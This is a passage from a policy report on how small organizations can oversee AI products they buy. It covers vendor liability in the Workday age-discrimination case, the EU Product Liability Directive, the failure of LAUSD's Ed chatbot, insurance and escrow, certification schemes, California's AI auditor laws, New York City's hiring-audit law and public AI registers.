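The firm could also get a better-tested product, because a vendor that may have to pay for discrimination has a reason to look for it. A small employer would rarely have enough applicants to do this itself. Suppose a tool advances 10% of applicants under 40 but only 8% of older ones. An 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level would require about 3,200 applicants in each group. A firm with 50 applicants a year, half of them over 40, would need almost 130 years. Workday says more than 11,500 organizations use its software, so it could reach that number quickly if it knew the applicants' ages.

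The theory does not help an employer that makes the discriminatory choice itself. If the employer sets the software to reject anyone who graduated before 2000, the vendor can argue that its product merely applied the employer's rule, as a spreadsheet would.

It may also fail to protect applicants to the smallest firms. The federal laws on race, sex and disability cover employers with at least 15 employees for at least 20 weeks of the year, and the age law sets the threshold at 20 employees. A 12-person firm is not an employer under any of them. Since the laws extend to agents of covered employers, the firm's vendor would probably not be liable for that firm's rejections either. The applicant would have to rely on state law.

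Vendors also have a reason to avoid becoming agents. The obvious way to do so is to leave every rejection formally to the customer, which would return human review to firms with little time for it. Workday already calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." Lin made this approach harder to use in 2025, when she held that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically.

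### From one applicant to 15,000

A single rejected applicant can rarely afford to prove a statistical pattern, so it matters a great deal whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite others to join his age claim in a collective action, which people have to opt in to. She reasoned in the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that they all raised the same question of whether Workday's system put applicants over 40 at a disadvantage. The answer would not depend on how qualified each person was or how much weight each employer gave the system's output.

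Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed about the case.

The certification was preliminary, and its only effect was to have applicants notified of the lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard Mobley had to meet a "low bar". Workday could ask Lin to reconsider after both sides had exchanged evidence.

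In March 2026, Lin held that the age law lets applicants, not just employees, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026), so a higher court could still end this part of the case. In June, Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to jobs and applicants outside the state, because Workday had allegedly directed its conduct from its headquarters there. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as stand-ins for disability. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its technology considers only qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously.

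More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to reject the proposed classes and break up the collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that the plaintiffs are challenging three different features, built by two companies and trained on different data, and that each customer switches on and configures these features itself. It also says there is no evidence that the software ever scored the great majority of those who joined.

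Workday also argues that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the plaintiffs joined the lawsuit after employers kept rejecting them, so they would report mostly bad outcomes from both groups even if the software did discriminate. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced with the features on and off.

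The data Workday handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not run an age analysis. That is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, but it also raises doubts about earlier oversight. If neither Workday nor its customers recorded ages, they could have checked their real applicants for age bias only by estimating ages from, for example, graduation dates.

Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, the agent theory will survive, but each plaintiff will have to pursue the age claim alone, and few would pay for expert statisticians over one lost job.

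### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union, by contrast, has extended its product liability rules to software. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person must show that the vendor's product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

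Only individuals can claim, and only for the types of damage on a closed list: death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. The list excludes property that its owner uses only for work, and data used for professional purposes. It does not mention discrimination or purely financial loss. Applied to products like those in the earlier cases, the directive gives these results:

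| What happens in an EU country | Can the person or organization claim from the vendor under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Sepsis software misses a case and the patient loses a kidney | Yes, if the software was defective |
| A false gun alert leaves a student with a diagnosed trauma disorder | Possibly, if a court considers the detector defective |
| Hiring software rejects an applicant because of her age | No, unless it also causes damage on the list |
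| A faulty update destroys a town's permit records | No, the data are professional |
| A hospital spends €50,000 investigating its faulty sepsis software | No, the hospital is not an individual |

A small deployer thus gains no right to recover its own losses. It may benefit indirectly, because an injured patient can also sue the vendor. The vendor cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the hospital should have caught the error, but the vendor may recover part of the money from the hospital afterward if national law allows. An insurer that has compensated the patient may also be able to take over the patient's claim.

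The directive also changes what counts as a defect. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must take into account any failure to fulfill that purpose, which could matter for sepsis software and gun detectors. Vendors also remain responsible for faults caused by their later updates or by their failure to supply an update needed for safety. A patient harmed by a bad update could therefore seek compensation from the vendor, not only from a small hospital that couldn't have known about the problem.

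#### How the burden of proof eases

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which would normally be close to impossible without access to the software. Under the directive, if the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the vendor must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.

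The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The safety rules will probably include the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but those have been postponed, and until they take effect the presumption based on safety rules will be less useful against AI vendors.

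The last presumption is for complex products. If the technology makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove the case even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its connection with the harm, is likely. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although the directive lets countries remove that defense.

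Each EU country must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. With fewer than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and another 12 of the 27 had draft laws, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait before using the new rules against a private vendor.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including some that the product rules don't cover. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it didn't expect lawmakers to agree. An applicant in the EU who suspects that hiring software discriminated against her must therefore rely mainly on national law and existing discrimination rules.

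### What the contract takes back

A deployer that loses money because of a faulty product usually has to seek compensation under its contract with the vendor. Software vendors' standard terms commonly cap what the vendor owes the customer, often at about a year's fees, and exclude indirect losses such as lost business. Suppose a firm pays $5,000 a year for a hiring tool and has to pay a rejected applicant $40,000. If the cap is one year's fees, the firm could recover at most $5,000 from the vendor, even if the vendor caused the whole problem.

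The cap does not bind the applicant, who never signed the contract. Under the agent theory she could claim from the vendor directly, and the EU directive bars vendors from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. But neither rule stops a vendor from recovering the money from its customer through an indemnity clause. Colorado's new act voids some of these clauses in discrimination cases.

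Reed Smith advises companies to review who covers whose losses, who must supply safety updates, and whether they will be able to get the information they need to defend a claim. This is sensible for a company whose vendor will negotiate, but a firm that buys on standard terms can do little more than find out what it has agreed to, unless it joins a group that negotiates for its members.

### The rise and fall of "Ed"

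In March 2024, the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest in the US with about 400,000 students, launched a chatbot called Ed. It was supposed to answer families' questions about grades and upcoming tests in several languages and help improve attendance. Superintendent Alberto Carvalho promoted it as a "personal assistant" for students. A startup called AllHere built it under a contract worth up to $6 million over five years, according to Education Week (2024).

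On June 14, less than three months after the launch, AllHere announced furloughs for most of its employees, according to a timeline in the AI Incident Database. Four days later, Prince George's County, a Maryland school district, learned that the company could no longer serve it. Joanna Smith-Griffin, AllHere's founder and chief executive, left the company, and a whistleblower raised concerns about how it had handled students' data. Los Angeles switched Ed off. Fortune (2026) reports that the district had already paid AllHere $3 million.

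Turning Ed off was about the only oversight the district could still carry out. Someone has to keep testing a chatbot that talks to children, read its logs and correct its mistakes, and most of the people who knew how Ed worked had lost their jobs. A cap on liability or a right to sue would not have given the district people to do this work.

AllHere then filed for bankruptcy. The AI Incident Database lists the filing as a liquidation in July 2024, while Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026), in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*, date it to September. In November, federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud* (2024). They accuse her of defrauding investors of nearly $10 million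 (Keierleber, 2024, *Feds Charge Once-Lauded AllHere AI Founder in $10M Scheme to Defraud Investors*). Since the alleged fraud was against investors, even a conviction might not return any money to the district.

In February 2026, the FBI searched Superintendent Carvalho's home and office. Sources told the Los Angeles Times that the search concerned the AllHere contract. Carvalho went on paid leave and resigned in June. He has denied wrongdoing through his lawyers, and he had not been charged with a crime when he resigned. In September, the district barred all students from using AI tools for the school year while it reviews its policies (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*).

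Education experts interviewed by Peetz Stephens and colleagues recommend vetting vendors thoroughly, involving several people in the decision, and trying a tool with a small group first. The district would have learned more about the chatbot from a trial, but probably not about AllHere's finances. Asking for AllHere's accounts might not have helped either, if prosecutors are right that the company's investors were deceived. A district with 1,000 students and one person in purchasing would have even less chance of spotting the trouble.

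### The judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell used the term "judgment-proof" for parties that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Liability works poorly on them. Victims can recover no more than the parties own, and the parties have too little reason to be careful because they ignore harm they would never have to pay for.

Suppose a vendor with $2 million in assets holds the records of 400,000 students. A leak would do $100 of harm to each student, or $40 million in total. The chance of a leak is 10% a year, and the vendor could cut it to 2% by spending $500,000 a year on security. The yearly benefit to students would be

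(0.10 − 0.02) × $40 million = $3.2 million,

so the security is well worth buying. But the vendor can lose no more than its $2 million, and its own benefit is only

(0.10 − 0.02) × $2 million = $160,000.

A vendor that cares only about money will save the $500,000. If the leak happens, each student can recover $5 at most. Doubling the damages would change nothing, since the vendor has only $2 million to lose.

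A vendor close to bankruptcy has even less to lose from a lawsuit. It is also likely to have laid off the people who monitor its product, as AllHere's furloughs illustrate, so the threat of liability is weakest when monitoring is most needed. Workday, by contrast, can pay for an ordinary discrimination claim, although a judgment covering millions of applicants might strain even a large company's finances.

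When the vendor can't pay, injured people will seek compensation from the deployer, which is usually still in business. A small deployer may have to pay for harm that only the vendor could have prevented. The EU directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. If vendors funded such a scheme through a flat fee, victims would receive some compensation, but a careless vendor would pay no more than a careful one.

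### Insurance and escrow

Liability insurance can restore both compensation and the incentive to take care. In the example, an insurer covering the full $40 million would expect to pay out $4 million a year without the extra security and $800,000 with it. If premiums matched those figures, the vendor would now buy the security, because spending $500,000 on it would save $3.2 million in premiums.

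The vendor won't buy this insurance voluntarily, because it risks only $2 million without coverage. Customers or the law would have to require it. The insurer must also be able to see how careful the vendor is. Shavell pointed out that if it can't, insurance may even reduce care, since the insurer pays for losses the vendor would otherwise have tried to avoid.

A small district could require proof of insurance before buying. This takes one contract clause and one certificate, but someone must check what the policy covers and whether the vendor is still paying for it. Reed Smith tells companies to check their existing policies for exclusions and for coverage of data loss and psychological injury, which suggests that companies shouldn't assume they are covered. Liability insurance also wouldn't have given Los Angeles a working chatbot, because it covers harm to others, not a vendor's failure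 to stay in business.

Escrow addresses that second problem. A neutral third party holds the software's code, and the customer receives it if the vendor fails. This is of limited use for a product like Ed, because the district would also need engineers to run it, access to the underlying AI model and a budget for both. Los Angeles might conceivably have managed this, but a small district would own code it couldn't use.

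Escrow is more useful to a small buyer. A third party holds the customer's money and releases it only as the vendor delivers. Paying in arrears does much the same without the third party. If Los Angeles had paid the $6 million in 60 equal monthly installments from the launch, it would have spent $300,000 after three months rather than $3 million. But a startup has to pay its engineers before the launch, so it might refuse those terms or raise its price. A fair compromise would be to pay for each finished stage of the work and hold back a share until the product had run for a year.

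### Whether vendors would leave small customers behind

Making vendors liable and requiring them to carry insurance would raise prices. In the data leak example, the vendor would spend $1.3 million a year, with $500,000 going to security and $800,000 to insurance. The Los Angeles contract could pay at most $1.2 million a year on average, so this hypothetical vendor could not serve the district at AllHere's price. That would not necessarily be a bad result. If the price is lower only because students bear the risk of a leak, it leaves out part of the product's cost.

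Small customers might still suffer more than large ones. A vendor that is liable for what its tool does in a customer's hands will want to check how the customer uses it. If that check costs $2,000 per customer, it adds 40% to a $5,000 subscription but only 0.2% to a $1 million one. The vendor might sell only to large employers, or offer small ones a version with fewer settings to misuse. The simpler version could suit a 20-person firm well, since it has nobody to adjust the settings.

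High prices for specialist tools could also lead small organizations to use general-purpose chatbots instead, as had already happened at some of the nonprofits interviewed about their use of AI. A firm that ranks applicants by pasting résumés into a chatbot might also lose the benefit of the agent theory. Unlike a spreadsheet, the chatbot evaluates the candidates, but its maker could argue that no employer had delegated hiring to it, a question *Mobley* does not settle.

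Lawsuits have not driven Workday out of the market so far. More than three years after Mobley sued, it still serves thousands of employers. But Workday is large, and no court has yet ordered it to pay him anything, so its experience is weak evidence of how a small vendor would respond to a judgment. When a larger manufacturer builds a small company's software into its own product, the EU directive lets the two agree that the manufacturer won't reclaim damages from the small company. The injured person can still sue both.

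Vendor liability helps small deployers most when the product itself is at fault and the vendor is solvent, because the vendor can then pay damages and is usually the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A startup may be just as able to prevent the harm but unable to pay, so the buyer has to secure the money in advance, through insurance or delayed payment.

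## Certification: hospitals, school products and auditors

A lawsuit can compensate people only after they are harmed, and only if the vendor can pay, so a small buyer would prefer to know beforehand whether a product is good. Certification is a cheap way to find out. An outside body checks something against a published standard and issues a certificate, so every buyer can rely on that one check. How much work this saves a buyer depends on what the body checked.

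| Who or what gets the certificate | Example | Question it helps a buyer or patient answer |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital | The Joint Commission's AI certification | Does this hospital have people and rules for overseeing AI? |
| A vendor | ISO/IEC 42001 | Does this company manage the risks of its AI systematically? |
| A product | Digital Promise's certificate for school software | Did the vendor design this product responsibly? |
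| An auditor | California's new designation | Is this auditor competent and independent? |

None of these certificates shows that a product works on a particular buyer's patients or pupils.

### A certificate for hospitals

The Joint Commission launched its certification for the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare in June 2026. It is voluntary, and an organization can apply even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The standards cover five areas, which Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists:

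- governance
- data management
- reducing risk and bias
- monitoring and validating safety and performance
- transparency, education and training.

The certification doesn't approve AI products and, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), it doesn't approve particular uses of AI either. A hospital could therefore hold the certificate while using a poor sepsis model, as long as it had a process that ought to catch the problem.

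Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced in July that it was the first to be certified. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, describes the review in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked an AI tool from the network's inventory and asked for everything about it, including the vendor contract and the network's evaluation data and risk assessment. The assessor then asked staff whether they followed the tool without question, ignored it or didn't know it existed.

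This method, called a tracer, can expose gaps that don't show in a written policy. An assessor tracing Baltimore County's gun detector would probably have asked the district for training records, which it could not produce, and asked principals how they would learn that safety staff had canceled an alert.

Tracers may also be more thorough at small hospitals, which have fewer tools to check. Suppose an assessor picks three tools at random. If a large system has 40 tools and oversees four of them badly, the assessor has a 28% chance of picking at least one of the four. If a small hospital has five tools and oversees one badly, the chance is 60%. But the assessor can pick only from the inventory, which won't include a chatbot that nurses use on their own phones.

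The fee depends on the organization's type and size, according to Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*. Preparing for the review is likely to cost more than the fee. Hackensack Meridian, which has 18 hospitals, needed only three weeks for the certification, but it had spent four years building its internal governance. The first certificate went to a large system, so it is little evidence of whether an independent hospital could get one, and independent hospitals test their models least.

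The Joint Commission says it had low-resource hospitals in mind when it wrote its standards. Its chief digital officer, William Walders, told Healthcare Dive that an early draft was more specific about who should sit on a hospital's AI committee. The drafters then considered places where the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler and sometimes draws blood. Walders said a clinic in Oklahoma shouldn't need seven people with seven titles to vet an ultrasound machine that contains AI. The final standards set out principles and let each organization decide how to meet them.

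This makes the certificate easier for a small hospital to get but harder for anyone else to interpret. One hospital might meet the monitoring standard with a team of analysts, and another with a nurse who looks into every sepsis alert. At a hospital with fewer than two alerts a week, the nurse may be the better choice. A patient who sees the certificate can't tell which arrangement the hospital has, or whether the hospital has found the model to be accurate.

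Certification mostly adds work for a small hospital, but it also provides a list of what the hospital should be doing and a visit from someone who can spot what it has missed. The hospital can get a similar list without applying, because the Coalition for Health AI, which helped develop the guidance behind the certification, has published playbooks on matters such as AI policies, risk assessments and managing vendors. Jeffries (2026) reports in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* that the American College of Radiology plans to start accrediting radiology facilities' use of AI at 10 pilot sites in 2027.

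### ISO/IEC 42001 and small firms

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organizations in any sector manage AI. Both vendors and deployers can seek certification. A certification body checks whether the organization has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. Net Health (2026), which sells software to healthcare providers, announced its certification in June.

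Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, call the standard "a low bar" because a certificate covers an organization's processes and documents, not the behavior of any system it has deployed. Certification still gives a small clinic reason to believe that someone at the vendor is responsible for handling fault reports, which can save the clinic some questions. The clinic should check that the certificate covers the part of the company that makes the product, and it also has to find out how accurate the product is.

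A 20-person firm is unlikely to seek the certificate for itself. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that most guidance on using AI implicitly assumes abundant resources. Small firms that can't follow it may give up on AI or adopt it without adequate protection. CSET suggests that they put an existing manager in charge, start with a limited use, and give the tool access only to the data it needs. It also advises them to ask how the vendor tested the product and to test the vendor's claims themselves, with outside help if necessary.

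Some useful tests are within a small firm's reach. The firm that scores recorded interviews could ask ten employees to answer the same questions, record each of them on a good and a cheap microphone at once, and compare the scores. If the microphone made no difference, the chance that all ten people would score lower on the cheap one would be

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 1,000. The test would take an afternoon and would tell the firm more about this fault than the vendor's certificate could.

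### Standards for school products

A school can't test everything this way. Suppose a chatbot's filter lets through 1% of harmful requests, and a teacher tries 50 of them. The chance that the filter blocks all 50 is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61,

so the teacher will probably conclude that it works. A specialist who tried 5,000 requests would expect to find 50 failures, and could do this once for every school that uses the product.

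Such a specialist could use standards from the UK's Department for Education. The department first issued them in January 2025 as safety expectations for generative AI products in schools, and revised them a year later. Under the standards, products should filter harmful content throughout a conversation, alert staff when a pupil tries to reach it, and resist attempts to bypass the safeguards. Vendors should also test new versions before releasing them.

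The standards give a school good questions to ask, but the department did not set up a body to test whether products meet the standards. When a vendor says that its product complies, the school has to decide whether to believe it, and in a village primary school that decision would probably fall to a teacher.

In the United States, the nonprofit Digital Promise awards a certificate called Responsibly Designed AI to school products. Vendors submit evidence showing, for example, how they reduce bias and protect data, and Digital Promise's reviewers assess it.

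Even a demanding product certificate can't cover how a school uses the product. A chatbot that is safe for 16-year-olds may not be safe for the eight-year-olds a school gives it to, and a school that uploads last year's bullying policy will get outdated answers. The product can also change after it is certified. If a vendor changes the underlying model every three months and a certificate lasts two years, the reviewers have seen only one of the eight versions that pupils will use.

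A certifier could deal with updates by naming the version it reviewed and requiring the vendor to report major changes. EU law similarly requires a vendor that substantially modifies a high-risk system to repeat its formal assessment. A small school could also require in its contract that the vendor tell it when a certificate no longer applies to the current version.

### California's laws on AI auditors

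A buyer that doesn't trust the vendor's evidence could hire an auditor, but then it needs to know whether the auditor is any good. On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on this subject.

The first creates a public registry of AI auditors, which the state's Government Operations Agency must open by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may conduct or sell a "covered AI audit", according to the text of the act in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a vendor has a procedure for investigating discrimination complaints without measuring how often its product discriminates.

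Registered auditors may not audit their own work. They also may not assign an audit to anyone who, as an employee of the client, had an important role in its subject matter during the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final act bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could start negotiating the day after they finish.

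The auditor must give the client a report with the results, suggested remedies, and the audit's limitations, including any data or access the auditor lacked. The act does not require anyone to publish this report.

The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary designation, "independent verification organization," for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria. The company being assessed may pay the auditor market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

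The legislature considerably reduced what an audit would do for a company in court. An early version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given companies with certified products a defense against injury claims. A later version would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final act, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This is better for people injured by a certified product, because they don't have to overcome a presumption in the developer's favor.

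#### What the laws do for a small town

Suppose the town of 6,000 that wants a chatbot is in California. Neither law requires anyone to audit the chatbot. If the vendor has paid for an audit anyway, the town clerk can ask for the report, read what the auditor could not examine, and look up the auditor in the registry. There she will also be able to see which standards the auditor applies and report misconduct. This would help her judge the audit, but she still wouldn't know whether the chatbot gives the right permit fees, because a covered audit examines controls.

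The town could hire an auditor to test the chatbot, but neither law provides money for this. Several towns could instead join together to ask the vendor for an audit, through a group such as the GovAI Coalition.

#### Supporters and opponents

The nonprofit Fathom sponsored SB 813, and several AI safety groups supported it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The committee's analysis, written for an earlier version of the bill, mentions a flight-booking program that American Airlines shared with its competitors in the 1980s. An audit found that the program listed American's flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. This example is a good argument for audits, but that audit examined what the program did, which California's covered audits are not required to examine.

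Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California had to take the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Workday, opposed the bills. It said they "put the cart before the horse" by regulating auditors before the standards for audits were ready. In a letter to McNerney, BSA (2026) pointed out that California has no general requirement for private companies to have their AI audited, and has not decided which uses of AI need it. It also objected that applicants for the designation don't need minimum experience, accreditation from a recognized body,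 or independently validated methods.

The objection about qualifications is strong. A small buyer who can't judge an auditor's methods will rely on the state's designation, so a weak designation could mislead the people it should help. But the agency has more than a year to write strict criteria, and the act lets it draw on the international standards that BSA prefers.

BSA also fears that companies will feel they have to buy audits to protect themselves in court. That pressure could be a benefit of the law when it falls on large vendors, since the audits would help their customers. But it would burden a 20-person deployer if a court treated the lack of an audit as a sign of carelessness. BSA asked for a clause barring courts from drawing that inference. The final act doesn't include one, although it does say that failing to comply with a standard is not enough on its own to establish liability.

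BSA proposes instead that companies assess the impact of high-risk systems themselves. Self-assessment is cheaper, but a small customer then has only the vendor's claims to rely on. Illinois has gone further than California by requiring yearly independent audits, though only of major developers of the most advanced AI, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Illinois law wouldn't cover a small company's hiring tool or permit chatbot either.

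### New York City's mandatory hiring audits

New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, a product that small firms buy. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

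The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts this result can keep using the tool, though it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to candidates. They found audits from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

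The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no posted audit might have no such tool, might believe its tool is exempt, or might be ignoring the law, and an applicant looking at its website can't tell which. An employer whose audit turned out badly also has a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to its tool.

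The city did little to check whether companies complied. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, and when the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls didn't reach the right place.

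The city relied on complaints from applicants, who can't complain about software they don't know is being used. An employer that ignores the law entirely is therefore less likely to attract a complaint than one that posts an audit with worrying results.

The law lets an employer that has never used a tool rely on an audit based on other employers' data. An employer that already uses the tool can do the same if it contributes its own data. This helps small employers because the vendor can arrange one audit for many customers. As with pooled tests of sepsis software, though, a good average may hide a bad result at one employer.

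### Why careless vendors may want certificates most

When certification is voluntary, the vendors that apply may be worse than those that don't. The economist Benjamin Edelman found this with privacy seals, which websites display to show that they handle personal data properly. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), he compared lists of certified websites with the results of automated tests for problems such as spyware and spam. Of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites.

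The explanation is adverse selection. A well-known company gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious one gains a great deal. If the certifier hardly checks, dubious companies get the seal too.

Suppose that 100 vendors sell school chatbots and 20 of them are careless. A quarter of the 80 careful vendors apply for a certificate, and so do three-quarters of the careless ones. That makes 20 careful and 15 careless applicants. If the certifier passes them all, the share of certified vendors that are careless is

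15 / (20 + 15) ≈ 43%,

compared with 5 out of 65, or 8%, of the vendors without a certificate. A school that insisted on the certificate would be much more likely to end up with a careless vendor.

A stricter check solves the problem. If the certifier rejects 10 of the 15 careless applicants and none of the careful ones, 20% of certified vendors are careless, the same share as in the whole market, so the certificate is useless but harmless. If the certifier rejects 14, only about 5% are careless, which makes the certificate useful.

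Another solution is to make every vendor apply for certification, for example by having a state buy only certified products. Careless vendors then lose their early advantage, but a school still learns nothing from a certificate that every vendor gets.

Edelman's result may not fully apply to AI. His safety tests measured more than privacy, and TRUSTe's seal was easy to get. The Joint Commission at least interviews staff and examines contracts, which should deter some careless applicants. A certificate based only on documents the vendor selects is more like TRUSTe's seal, especially if nobody rechecks the vendor. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping its promised yearly rechecks in more than 1,000 cases, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

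### When the audited company pays

Certifiers have a reason to be lenient when their clients choose and pay them. Suppose a vendor pays an auditor $20,000 a year and plans to stay for another five years. A damning report could cost the auditor $100,000 in future fees, and more if other vendors hear about it. California's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this incentive, because the vendor can hire a different auditor next time.

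Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some measurements. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

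A state could do the same for AI by charging vendors a fee, assigning the auditors itself and repeating a sample of the tests. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because two inspectors can measure the same chimney but may not agree on how to test a chatbot. The state would first have to set standard test questions and keep them secret so that vendors couldn't prepare for them.

Publishing the full reports, including failures, would also help. A small school could then read what the auditor found instead of relying on a seal, and researchers could notice an auditor that never fails anyone.

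### Who gets audited at all

Most AI systems never receive an independent audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of deployed systems over ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Latin American governments alone are known to have used 234 algorithms. In the UK, a 2024 government study counted 524 firms that sell services for checking AI.

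One audit they describe examined the behavior of a model that a Latin American government used to find children at risk. The model drew on records of 3.9 million children, but it actually predicted whether the authorities would separate a child from the family, which happened to about 3 in 1,000 children. The developers reported a high AUROC of 0.94, yet at the threshold in use the model missed 27% of those separations.

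The system flagged the 5% of children with the highest scores. If these rates held for all 3.9 million, it would flag 195,000 children, and the authorities would have separated about 8,500 of them, or one in 23, from their families. A certificate for good management could have confirmed that the government documented its model and still revealed none of this. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

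The paper argues that audits are rare because nobody has to pay for them, and that auditors would appear if somebody had to. Its authors work for Eticas, an auditing organization that would benefit from more demand for audits, but their experience supports the argument. With money from a German development program, Eticas assessed 13 projects in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, including a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a tool that estimates coffee harvests in Uganda. The teams shared their data and code willingly, and the assessors found risks worth fixing in every system. Teams that fixed them got no certificate, no advantage in winning contracts and no better funding.

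Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. A state that gives small towns or schools grants to buy AI could do the same if it also paid for the evaluation.

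## Public registers of AI: the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

Families scored by the Latin American child-risk model could not read the audit that found its faults. An AI register is a public list of the AI systems or algorithms that public bodies use, and it is meant to make such secrecy harder. It also looks like the cheapest oversight for a small council, because people outside the council would check the systems.

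A register improves a system only if a public body lists the system, someone outside reads the entry, that person spots a problem, and the body then has to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that public bodies list 60% of their systems and that a competent outsider reads 20% of the entries. Suppose also that 30% of faults are visible in an entry, and that bodies fix half of the faults people report. The share of faulty systems that get fixed this way is

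0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.018,

or less than 2%. Listing every system would raise that only to 3%. Governments usually measure progress by counting entries, which doesn't show whether anyone reads them.

### The Dutch register

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received. Its tools included a risk-scoring model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, later described the national Algorithm Register in a written question as a response to the scandal.

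A register might have helped the parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal if the tax authority had listed nationality among the model's inputs, because a lawyer who read the entry would have had grounds to object. The register would not have changed the rules that made families repay large sums over small mistakes.

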